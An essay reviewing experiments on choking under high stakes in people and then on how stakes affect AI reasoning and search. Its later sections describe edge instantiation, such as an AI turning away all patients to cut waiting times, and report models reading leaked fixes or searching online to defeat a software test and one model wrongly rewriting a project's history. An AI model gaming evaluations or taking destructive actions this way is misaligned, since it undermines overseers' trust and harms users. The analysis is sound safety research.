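Late in 2002, research assistants from a college in Madurai ran the experiment with 87 residents of a rural town. Participants had an average of 5.6 years of schooling, about half owned a bicycle, and none owned a car. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a maximum payment of 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. The average person in rural India spent 495 rupees a month, so someone who did very well in all six games at the highest rate would earn the equivalent of nearly five months of average spending.

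Each game had two targets. Reaching the harder one earned the full payment, reaching the easier one earned half, and anything less earned nothing. In Packing Quarters, people had to fit nine metal quarter-circles into a frame, within two minutes for the full payment or four minutes for half. Eight pieces fit easily, but all nine fit only in a particular arrangement. Two games tested concentration. People repeated a sequence of coloured lights in one (Simon) and recalled the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning in the other. The other three tested motor skill. People steered a steel ball through a maze with holes (Labyrinth), threw tennis balls at a target (Dart Ball), or moved two rods apart and together to drop a ball into the furthest hole (Roll-Up).

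The table shows how much people earned as a share of the most they could have earned.

| Game | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Simon | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Last three digits | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Labyrinth | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Dart Ball | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Roll-Up | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| Average | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Raising the payment from 4 to 40 rupees made no difference on average, but raising it to 400 almost halved the share. People playing for 400 rupees reached the harder target in 6% of games, compared with 22% for 40 rupees and 26% for 4. The largest fall was in Packing Quarters. Thirteen of the 30 people playing for 40 rupees finished it within four minutes, but three of the 29 playing for 400 did.

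The overall fall in performance is too large to attribute to chance, but the results for single games are less certain because each group had only about 29 people. Ariely and colleagues found a significant difference in earnings between the 400-rupee group and the other two groups combined in Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth, but not in the other three games. In Dart Ball, people playing for 400 rupees did slightly better than those playing for 4. Because pay depended on reaching targets, some falls in earnings were larger than the falls in performance. In the digit game, people playing for 400 rupees averaged 4.6 correct answers, 6% fewer than the 4.9 averaged by those playing for 4, but their share of the maximum payment was a quarter lower.

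The researchers had expected high pay to interfere with motor skill and creativity but not with concentration. They also asked 60 other people to predict the results for Simon and Packing Quarters from a description of the experiment. These people expected performance to improve with pay, as did the researchers who forecast the Nairobi results.

Yet the hundredfold rise in pay that Enke and colleagues tested in Nairobi did not lower scores overall. Several differences between the two settings could matter. The Nairobi students had more time than they needed and answered exam-like questions on computers. People in the Indian town had strict limits on time or attempts and played one at a time with an experimenter.

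### Typing, adding and solving anagrams

Ariely and colleagues next tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), near the end of term when many were short of money. In one task, students searched grids of 12 numbers for the two that added up to 10. At the low rate, solving ten grids in four minutes earned $15, and each further grid earned $1.50, up to a total of $30. The high rate paid ten times as much, up to $300. In the other task, students alternated between the "v" and "n" keys as many times as they could in four minutes, for similar payments. Every student did both tasks at both rates, after an unpaid practice round.

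The high rate improved key-pressing (p < 0.001) but reduced the share of the maximum payment that students earned from adding (p = 0.014). Fewer students also solved the ten grids they needed to earn anything, though this result was borderline (p = 0.056). Since the same students did both tasks for the same money, the high rate evidently made them try harder, but this helped only with key-pressing, which needed no thought. However, 24 students is a small sample, and the significance tests seem to treat their 96 scores as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest.

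The last experiment kept pay constant at 33 cents per anagram and varied whether anyone was watching. Thirty-nine students at the University of Chicago solved sets of three anagrams, either privately or standing in front of their group. They solved 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 in public. This is clear evidence that an audience can hurt performance, but it doesn't show whether higher pay can.

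Ariely and colleagues say in their abstract that very high rewards harmed performance "with some important exceptions". Key-pressing is the clearest exception. They count worse performance in eight of their nine tasks, but that total includes Dart Ball and the anagrams. They expect that introducing pay, or slightly raising small payments, will often improve performance, and that the harm begins only above some level of pay. Their data from India are consistent with this, since the harm appeared only at 400 rupees, but three pay levels are too few to locate the turning point.

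### A similar experiment in Chile

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Indian experiment. The closest study is *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses* (Macera, 2025), which gave the MIT adding task to 293 students at three Chilean universities. Solving ten grids earned about $13 at the low rate and $133 at the high one. A student who solved all 20 grids at the high rate would earn about $300, as much as a research assistant earned in a month.

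Macera tested whether practising a task or liking it protects people from choking. She randomly split one set of recruits into two groups. One had only a four-minute unpaid round before the paid rounds, while the other could practise for up to 20 minutes. A third group had answered a flyer that asked, "Are you fast at adding up numbers?"

| Group | Students | Grids solved at low pay | Grids solved at high pay | Change |
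|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short unpaid round | 144 | 6.2 | 5.8 | −6% (not significant) |
| Longer practice | 65 | 6.3 | 6.8 | +9% |
| Volunteers for a maths study | 84 | 7.4 | 8.3 | +12% |

Macera had six times as many students as the MIT experiment and found no significant harm in the group most like the original one. The margin of error runs from a fall in performance of about 14% to a rise of about 3%, so high pay may have done moderate harm but is unlikely to have helped much. The payment scheme may have weakened the response, because a student who can see that she won't solve the ten grids needed to earn anything has no reason to try harder. Only 16% of these students solved ten at the low rate and 12.5% at the high rate, so most earned nothing from either round.

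Half of the students in this group did worse at the high rate and 40% did better. Macera concludes that large rewards help some people and harm others. But the computer filled the grids with random numbers, so a student's score would have varied between rounds even at the same pay. A second round at the low rate would have shown how much of the variation was due to chance.

Practice turned the small fall into a rise. Macera randomised practice, so this is good evidence that unfamiliarity makes people more vulnerable to high stakes. Practising under pressure may help too. *Pressure training for performance domains*, a meta-analysis of 14 studies in sport and law enforcement, found that people who had trained this way did better in later tests under pressure (g = 0.67). The studies averaged 28 participants each, so selective publication could have inflated the estimate.

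### Distraction, self-monitoring and over-arousal

Psychologists have three main explanations for choking, and each has different implications for a person who has to search for a solution. According to distraction theories, worries about the result take up working memory. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Beilock and others that used modular arithmetic. A statement such as 47 ≡ 19 (mod 4) is true if the difference between the first two numbers, here 28, is divisible by 4. Under pressure, people made more mistakes on problems that required them to keep intermediate results in mind. They did as well as usual on problems they had practised so often that they could remember the answers.

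If high stakes hurt performance by distracting people, someone searching under pressure should forget which options they have tried and have trouble comparing several at once. They might look at as many options as usual, or more, and still choose badly. Writing down what they have found should help.

The second explanation is that people start to monitor a skill they normally carry out automatically. Baumeister proposed this in 1984. According to Scientific American, Beilock and Carr concluded from experiments on golf putting that people choke by paying too much attention to a well-learned skill. In an experiment by Gray, expert baseball players in a batting simulator missed more often under pressure. They also became better at saying which way their bat was moving when a tone sounded, a sign that they were attending to their movements.

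Monitoring one's own steps should do little harm to a deliberate search, because a person who compares options one by one already pays attention to each step. But it could harm a search that depends on a trained eye, as when a radiologist notices a faint shadow on an X-ray without knowing what drew her attention to it.

Over-arousal theories go back to a 1908 experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson gave animals electric shocks for entering the wrong part of a cage. The animals learned fastest with medium-strength shocks. *Under pressure*, a review of research on humans and other species, explains that a very attractive reward can create an urge to respond quickly, which helps with simple tasks but causes mistakes in complex or unfamiliar ones. Ariely and colleagues cite older work suggesting that strong motivation narrows attention. Over-arousal is the explanation that most clearly predicts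 less search, since an over-aroused person should stop sooner and consider fewer kinds of solution.

People may choke for more than one of these reasons at once. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, a study of professional darts, notes that some researchers see distraction and monitoring as complementary. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* says that all three processes may interact. Yu (2015), in *Choking under pressure*, argues that brain-imaging studies favour distraction and over-arousal. Many of the experiments that support monitoring involve practised movements.

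### Experiments that separate the explanations

DeCaro and colleagues separated the effects of distraction from those of monitoring by asking students to sort coloured shapes into two categories. In one version, a single feature, such as whether a symbol was red or green, decided the category, and students could find the rule by testing one idea after another. In the other version, a shape belonged to the first category if at least two of three features had particular values. Few people work out such a rule in words, and most gradually get a feel for which shapes belong together. A reward for reaching a target made students worse at learning the single-feature rule, while being watched made them worse at learning the two-of-three rule.

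Finding the single-feature rule requires searching through possible explanations, so this result is some of the most direct evidence that an incentive can harm search. Markman and colleagues had found the same harm in 2006, when they promised participants money for themselves and a partner. The money also improved learning of the categories that people acquire by feel. Distraction explains both results, because worries interfere with testing ideas but not with gradual learning. Over-arousal can also explain them, since it should help with tasks that people do largely automatically. These experiments are therefore evidence against monitoring as the reason that money causes choking, but they don't show whether distraction or over-arousal is the better explanation.

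Some research in sport also suggests that money and audiences have different effects. Katsumata (2023), in *Investigating Choking Under Pressure in Novice Participants Across Digital and Live Platforms*, describes an experiment by Mesagno and others in which experienced field hockey players did worse when their peers watched and a camera recorded them for their coaches to study, but better when they could win money. They did not choke when they had both the audience and the chance to win money. Pennanen and Oksama (2026), in *Pressure in the spotlight*, cite a table tennis experiment in which incentives made players worse at choosing shots, while being watched made them worse at playing them.

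Pennanen and Oksama also mention findings that don't fit this pattern. In one experiment, being watched harmed performance on a standard test of attention, and in another, an incentive harmed performance of a simple movement. Seven earlier reviews of related research on attention and movement had concluded that people learn and perform movements better when they concentrate on the effect, such as the motion of a golf club, than on their own arms. *Reporting bias, not external focus*, by McKay, Corson and colleagues, attributes this apparent advantage to selective reporting. Their analysis doesn't test choking, but monitoring theories rest on a similar idea about why attention to one's own movements does harm.

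### How reliably does pressure cause choking?

Katsumata, at Michigan State University, tried to produce choking in two tasks that had produced it for other researchers. In an online experiment, 144 students solved modular arithmetic problems. Before the test rounds, they read that they and a partner would each win $5 if the pair's average score was in the top 20%. They also read that the partner had already done well enough and that experts would study a recording of their screen. None of this was true, and everyone received the $5. Students were no less accurate in the test rounds than in the practice rounds, and they answered faster.

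A golf experiment used a similar story with 109 students, most of them beginners. They putted at a target eight feet away, with 40 practice putts before each set of 20 test putts, and repeated this three times. Their putts landed significantly closer to the target in the test rounds, and only a quarter of the students did worse under pressure.

In the golf experiment, 85% of the students reported feeling the pressure and 71% believed the story, compared with 79% and 43% online. But the test rounds always followed practice, so improvement with experience could have hidden some choking. Beilock and Carr's participants had 270 practice putts before choking appeared, and Katsumata's may not have developed a skill automatic enough for monitoring to disrupt. Five dollars is also far less than a month's spending, so these failures are stronger evidence about the usual laboratory methods than about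 Ariely and colleagues' result.

Katsumata also tested whether the same people choke consistently. The study calculated each student's difference between practice and test rounds twice, once from the odd-numbered attempts and once from the even-numbered ones. The two sets of differences were barely correlated for arithmetic accuracy (0.22) and putting (−0.12). Only response times in arithmetic were fairly consistent (0.63). A researcher who labels people "chokers" after one such session may therefore be recording mostly chance.

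The wider literature is similarly inconsistent. *Performance Under Pressure*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, includes a meta-analysis of experiments on pressure. The effects varied widely, and none of the features researchers had proposed to explain the variation predicted whether pressure would help or harm performance. The dissertation also examined the significant p-values in studies that claimed to have found such features. A real effect should produce many values far below the usual threshold of 0.05, whereas chance findings reported only because they reached significance should produce very small values no more often than values just below the threshold. The p-values gave no good evidence that the claimed features mattered. This is a problem for distraction and monitoring theories, since both depend on predicting which tasks will suffer.

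Sport offers larger stakes and highly trained people, but the comparisons are harder to interpret. An Australian study that Ariely and colleagues cite found that elite basketball players made a smaller share of their free throws in games than in training, but players in games are also more tired and face a crowd. Darts is easier to interpret, because players always throw from the same distance and their opponents can't interfere. Macera cites a 2020 study by Teeselink and others in which professional darts players seemed less prone to choking than amateurs. A simple version of monitoring theory would predict the opposite, because professionals' throws are more automatic, but players who choke often are unlikely to become professionals. Pressure may affect even the best athletes, since Macera also cites a 2024 study that found effects among world champions and Olympic skiers.

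University entrance tests have high stakes and depend on thinking rather than movement. In research by Schlosser and others that Macera describes, people took the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and then repeated it in a voluntary session where nothing depended on the result. Most did at least as well in the real test, while about 25% scored higher in the voluntary session. Some of that 25% may have choked in the real test, but familiarity with the questions or ordinary variation in scores could also explain their improvement.

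### Worse scores with the same amount of search

Most choking experiments record scores but not how people searched. In Packing Quarters, for example, people playing for 400 rupees may have tried fewer arrangements than people playing for less, repeated the same ones without noticing, or tried just as many with shaking hands. The same uncertainty applies to Glucksberg's candle problem.

In a timed task, searching more carefully can lower the score. An MIT student who needed 24 seconds per grid would finish ten in four minutes and earn $150 at the high rate. If she checked her sums more carefully because of the money and took 27 seconds per grid, she would finish only eight and earn nothing.

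In Macera's experiment, the computer timed each answer, which gives some idea of what people did. Students whose only practice was the short unpaid round spent about 33 seconds on each of the first three grids at the low rate and 34 at the high rate. They did not noticeably speed up or slow down, though the margin of error is about four seconds either way. Students with more practice sped up from about 37 seconds at the low rate to 29 at the high rate and solved more grids. Macera had not planned these comparisons, and the times include wrong answers, so some students may have given up sooner on difficult grids.

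Pennanen and Oksama measured how people gathered information more directly. Thirty students switched between four simple tasks on one screen while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers found no evidence for their predictions that an incentive would lower scores and draw students' attention to the less important tasks. An unplanned analysis showed that students did worse when someone was watching, although their eyes still moved between the tasks in much the same way. Pennanen and Oksama suspect that self-consciousness disrupted the fast, precise mouse movements the tasks required but left the students' attention unchanged.

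## Do the human results suggest that high stakes would push AI systems to extreme solutions?

Worry and excitement may explain why people sometimes do worse when more is at stake. Software may have neither, so an AI system with a lot at stake might search further than a person would. Some AI safety researchers argue from the cost-benefit rule that if a system gives success a very high score, even a small improvement in its plan can justify a lot of computing time. The system would then search longer and consider more kinds of plan. It would find plans with higher scores, and the researchers worry that the highest-scoring plans may be unusual or harmful.

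The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for cases where a system meets its goal in an extreme way that its designers did not want. Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to reduce the average waiting time in its emergency department. An ordinary plan would be to add nurses at busy hours, but turning every patient away would score better because nobody would wait.

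A common objection is that real systems have limited time and computing power, so they will accept the first plan that works well enough, usually an ordinary one.

### How far would a system have to search?

The stopping rule for offers can put numbers on this disagreement. Suppose a system examines plans one at a time, at a cost of c each, and ordinary plans score anywhere between 0 and s. One plan in 1,000 is a loophole, which scores higher than any ordinary plan but which the designers would reject. The system doesn't expect loopholes, so it sets its threshold r as if all plans were ordinary, which makes 1−r equal to √(2c/s). It accepts every loophole it meets, but only a share 1−r of the ordinary plans. The chance that it ends up with a loophole is therefore

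0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999(1−r)).

| Stakes divided by cost per plan (s/c) | Average number of plans examined | Chance of accepting a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 66 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 414 | 41% |

The objection is largely right at the lowest stakes, although a system that made thousands of such decisions would still accept some loopholes. It fails at higher stakes because the system rejects more of the ordinary plans but still accepts every loophole it finds. A fixed limit on search would protect the designers better. A system that could examine only seven plans would have at most a 0.7% chance of finding a loophole, however high the stakes.

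The example also shows that the argument depends on three assumptions. First, searching must carry some penalty, or the system will search up to its limit at any stakes, but that penalty must not rise as fast as the stakes. Second, the system must be able to find new plans. If it only gathers evidence about a fixed list of options, it can't choose anything more extreme than what is on the list. Third, plans that exploit loopholes must score well on the system's goal. If the hospital's goal also counted the health of the patients it turned away, a wider search would lead to better plans.

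### Which steps does the human evidence support?

The human experiments best support the claim that higher stakes increase effort, because people thought considerably longer when far more money was at stake. The evidence that they search more widely is weaker. The students in Basel drew more cards for higher pay, but the two pay levels were tested in separate studies. Lemonade sellers on performance pay mostly fine-tuned a familiar recipe.

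None of these experiments measured how extreme the chosen solution was. Most had a correct answer or a short list of options, so their participants had no harmful loophole to find. The lemonade sellers had far more options, but none of their recipes could hurt anyone.

Higher pay often made people's answers less scattered, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. A system that searches carefully could make fewer careless mistakes and still find more loopholes, so this result doesn't count against the argument that high stakes would push AI systems to extreme solutions.

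### Differences between people and software

A computer program uses time and electricity but, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or bored. Each extra step of search may therefore have a far smaller downside for a program, so it could search much more than a person at the same stakes. Human experiments would then underestimate how much a program searches.

A programmer can also build a system that follows the cost-benefit rule exactly, as Callaway and colleagues' route-planning program did. The designers of such a system can calculate how it would respond to higher stakes, so they don't need evidence from human volunteers to predict it.

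Software may also be immune to choking. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories changed the decisions of two reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The average shift was −1.4%, with a 95% interval from −9.3% to 6.5%. This is only indirect evidence, because reading an emotional story differs from having a lot to lose.

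Other similarities make the human results more relevant. A program can lack the right strategy, just as a person can lack cognitive capital. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports how a small model, Nemotron-4B, did on hard problems. Its responses under 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. The long responses probably include the hardest problems, so their length may not have caused the failures. But the additional reasoning rarely led to a solution, much as extra minutes didn't help the students in Nairobi with the abstract problems.

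More reasoning can make an answer worse. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that the benefit of additional reasoning shrank as models did more of it, and that models that reasoned longer sometimes abandoned correct answers. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told chemistry models to think more, to consider alternatives or to commit to an answer. None of these instructions improved accuracy. Most changes were for the worse, and the largest was 1.03 percentage points. In one model, the losses came from answers in a format the grading program couldn't read, so they don't show that its chemistry got worse.

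### Giving up and carrying on

People and reasoning models may also differ in when they stop working on a hard problem. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed their attempts at 400 visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule and applying it to a grid. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models more tokens. But among attempts at the same puzzle, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

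One explanation is that people often give up when they stop making progress, while models carry on. People's edit records partly support this. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79, so some people gave up early and others worked hard without success.

The pattern was similar for short questions that test intuition. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer for both on a third task, about relations between things. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that task, so the result is uncertain.

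The data include only one answer from each model to each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models. If weaker models write more, the same pattern would appear even if no model persisted longer when stuck. Wang's data also didn't vary the stakes, and people might persist more for a larger reward, as the students in Nairobi did.

A model can persist without searching widely. On the relational task, models repeated phrases more in failed attempts than in successful attempts of the same length. In the loophole example, a model that keeps returning to the same plan is no more likely to find a loophole. Wang suggests that the models may continue because they overestimate what another step will achieve, or because their training rewarded length itself.

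*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) reports that models reason for longer when a task is logically more complex, and interprets this as resource-rational behaviour. But a more complex task may simply need more steps, so the finding doesn't show how a model would respond if the same task mattered more.

Raising the stakes can mean several things for a language model. A user can write in the prompt that a good answer is worth $1,000. A developer can change the rewards for correct answers during training. An operator can also choose a setting that makes the model reason longer, without changing what a good answer is worth.

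### Stakes named in a prompt

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, multiplied the stated stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000. In one task, four language models divided 100 points between two investments in each of 25 rounds. Each investment had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out, and the number of dollars per point varied. The researchers then scored the choices for consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain all 25 choices.

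Higher stakes made a clear difference to only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which became less consistent. Its index fell from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80 as the stakes rose. When the model divided money between itself and someone else, its index fell from 0.99 to 0.94 at the highest stakes. Larger numbers may have been harder for this small model to work with. Two of the other models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, already had an index of almost exactly 1, so they had almost no room to improve. The models had to answer with numbers alone, so the experiment couldn't show whether higher stakes made them reason for longer.

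Promising payment doesn't seem to improve accuracy either. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including one much like the adding task that Ariely and colleagues gave MIT students. The models got 68.6% right when promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1% when told there was no payment. Each figure comes from 3,680 attempts, so an average effect of more than a few percentage points is unlikely.

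Belotti and colleagues argue that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computational process. That claim is too strong for reasoning models, which do more computation when they write more tokens before answering. The experiment was also a poor test of extra effort. Models scored at least 90% on half of the tasks, and the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. They compared accuracy with and without the promised payment, but not the amount of reasoning.

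Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, did measure length. They gave five models 1,305 tasks, from writing stories to solving equations. They promised $1,000 for success in some prompts and threatened a loss of money in others. GPT-4o then rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 7.

| Model | Tokens, money not mentioned | Tokens, $1,000 reward | Tokens, threatened loss | Quality, money not mentioned → $1,000 reward |
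|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 512 | 461 | 598 | 5.77 → 5.48 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 504 | 501 | 538 | 5.65 → 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 | 455 | 484 | 5.28 → 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 452 | 440 | 470 | 5.11 → 5.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 761 | 830 | 845 | 5.46 → 5.37 |

The promised reward significantly shortened the answers of three models and lengthened those of one. It lowered the quality rating of all five, though usually by only about 0.1 points. The threatened loss lengthened four models' answers and shortened Llama's. People also drew more cards when they could lose points, but the models may have learned this pattern from human writing. None of the five is a reasoning model, so these figures measure the length of the answer, not how much reasoning came before it.

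*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of reasoning length. It tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token limit for the whole exam. In one version, each question was randomly assigned a value between 1 and 15 points, and the models were prompted to get the highest possible total score. A good strategy is to prioritize high-value questions that don't take too many tokens.

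| Questions in the exam | Correlation of reasoning length with points | With position in the exam | With difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.38 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and spent fewer tokens on the later ones. The number of points a question was worth made almost no difference. When told to plan, the models spread their effort over more questions but didn't direct it to the ones worth more points.

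The points really determined the score, so disbelief can't easily explain this result the way it could with an imaginary $1,000. Kahneman and Peavler's participants responded much more strongly to differences in what each word was worth. But the exam tested how models divide a fixed amount of reasoning, not whether higher stakes would increase the total. All seven models came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the result may not apply to other companies' models.

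Other features of a prompt can also change how long a model reasons. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, found that wording typical of a test lengthened one model's reasoning by hundreds to more than a thousand characters, with limited or inconsistent gains in accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), by contrast, two models reasoned less when the prompt contained a long input, and they solved more problems when researchers added an instruction to check everything again. Mentioning high stakes could therefore change the length of reasoning simply because it makes the prompt sound like a test or makes it longer.

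Models can also react to numbers in ways that have little to do with stakes. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same number changed one model's cooperation rate by as much as 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the five models' rates often moved in opposite directions. Much of the change happened when the payoffs were very small, where a person would hardly notice a difference.

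Money may also be the wrong reward for a language model, since the model can't spend it. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test with stakes that might matter more to a model. Some prompts tell the model that its winnings determine how many extra processor cores someone will receive, or how strongly its future responses will be steered towards being helpful. The test measures whether such stakes change how willing models are to gamble, not how long they reason.

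### Rewards during training

A reward in training changes the model itself, unlike a promise of a reward in a prompt. Training makes responses that earned high rewards more likely in future, so a model can learn how much reasoning to do even if no prompt mentions stakes.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, used this method to teach a small model to choose between answering immediately, reasoning briefly and reasoning at length. The reward made each choice worthwhile at a different response length. The average response fell by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. The model was more accurate when it chose to reason less, which suggests it had learned to save long reasoning for harder problems.

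The model learned to respond to difficulty, but a developer could also make it reason for longer by raising the stakes. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.05 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. Using another 4,000 tokens would subtract 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. If a correct answer earns 10 points and the token penalty stays the same, a gain of just over 2 percentage points is enough.

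Multiplying both the reward and the token penalty by 10 would leave that choice unchanged. The training method that Kassenaar and colleagues used, Group Relative Policy Optimization, also usually removes the overall scale of rewards, because it compares several responses to the same question and divides the differences between their rewards by the spread. A large reward therefore encourages a long search only if it is large compared with the penalty for using more tokens.

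### Reasoning effort that the operator sets

Many companies let users choose how much reasoning a model does. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested this setting on eight models, using the same tasks at each level. Changing the setting doesn't change what success is worth, so the results can't show whether higher stakes lead to more search, but they can help show the effects of more search.

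In one set of tasks, models had to fix real software. The project files included a record of past changes, which sometimes contained the correct fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the record and restricted internet access, the model still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3% of the tasks with the record available and 59.1% without it.

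Of these results, this one is closest to edge instantiation. With more effort, the model used a different kind of solution, which improved its score but defeated the purpose of the test. Longer searching alone may not explain the change. On tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, the average number of steps roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, while the share of tasks on which it read the fix rose nearly fivefold. OpenAI may have trained the model to work differently at each effort setting.

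However, the solution wasn't very extreme. Programmers often consult a project's history, and reading it harmed nobody. The solution also wasn't hard to find. This weakens the objection that limited systems will stop at ordinary plans, because a loophole can be easy to find and take less work than solving the problem properly.

A more damaging action occurred in one task, which involved cleaning up a software project. At maximum effort, the model GLM-5.2 rewrote the project's history and removed a change it should have kept. It completed the task correctly at lower effort. Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once at each effort level, so the difference could be due to chance.

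Much of the additional effort went into checking. On the software tasks, all eight models checked more at high effort, both when they succeeded and when they failed. More effort didn't always improve the results. On a separate set of 89 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort. The extra effort let it solve five more tasks, but it failed eight that it had solved at high effort.
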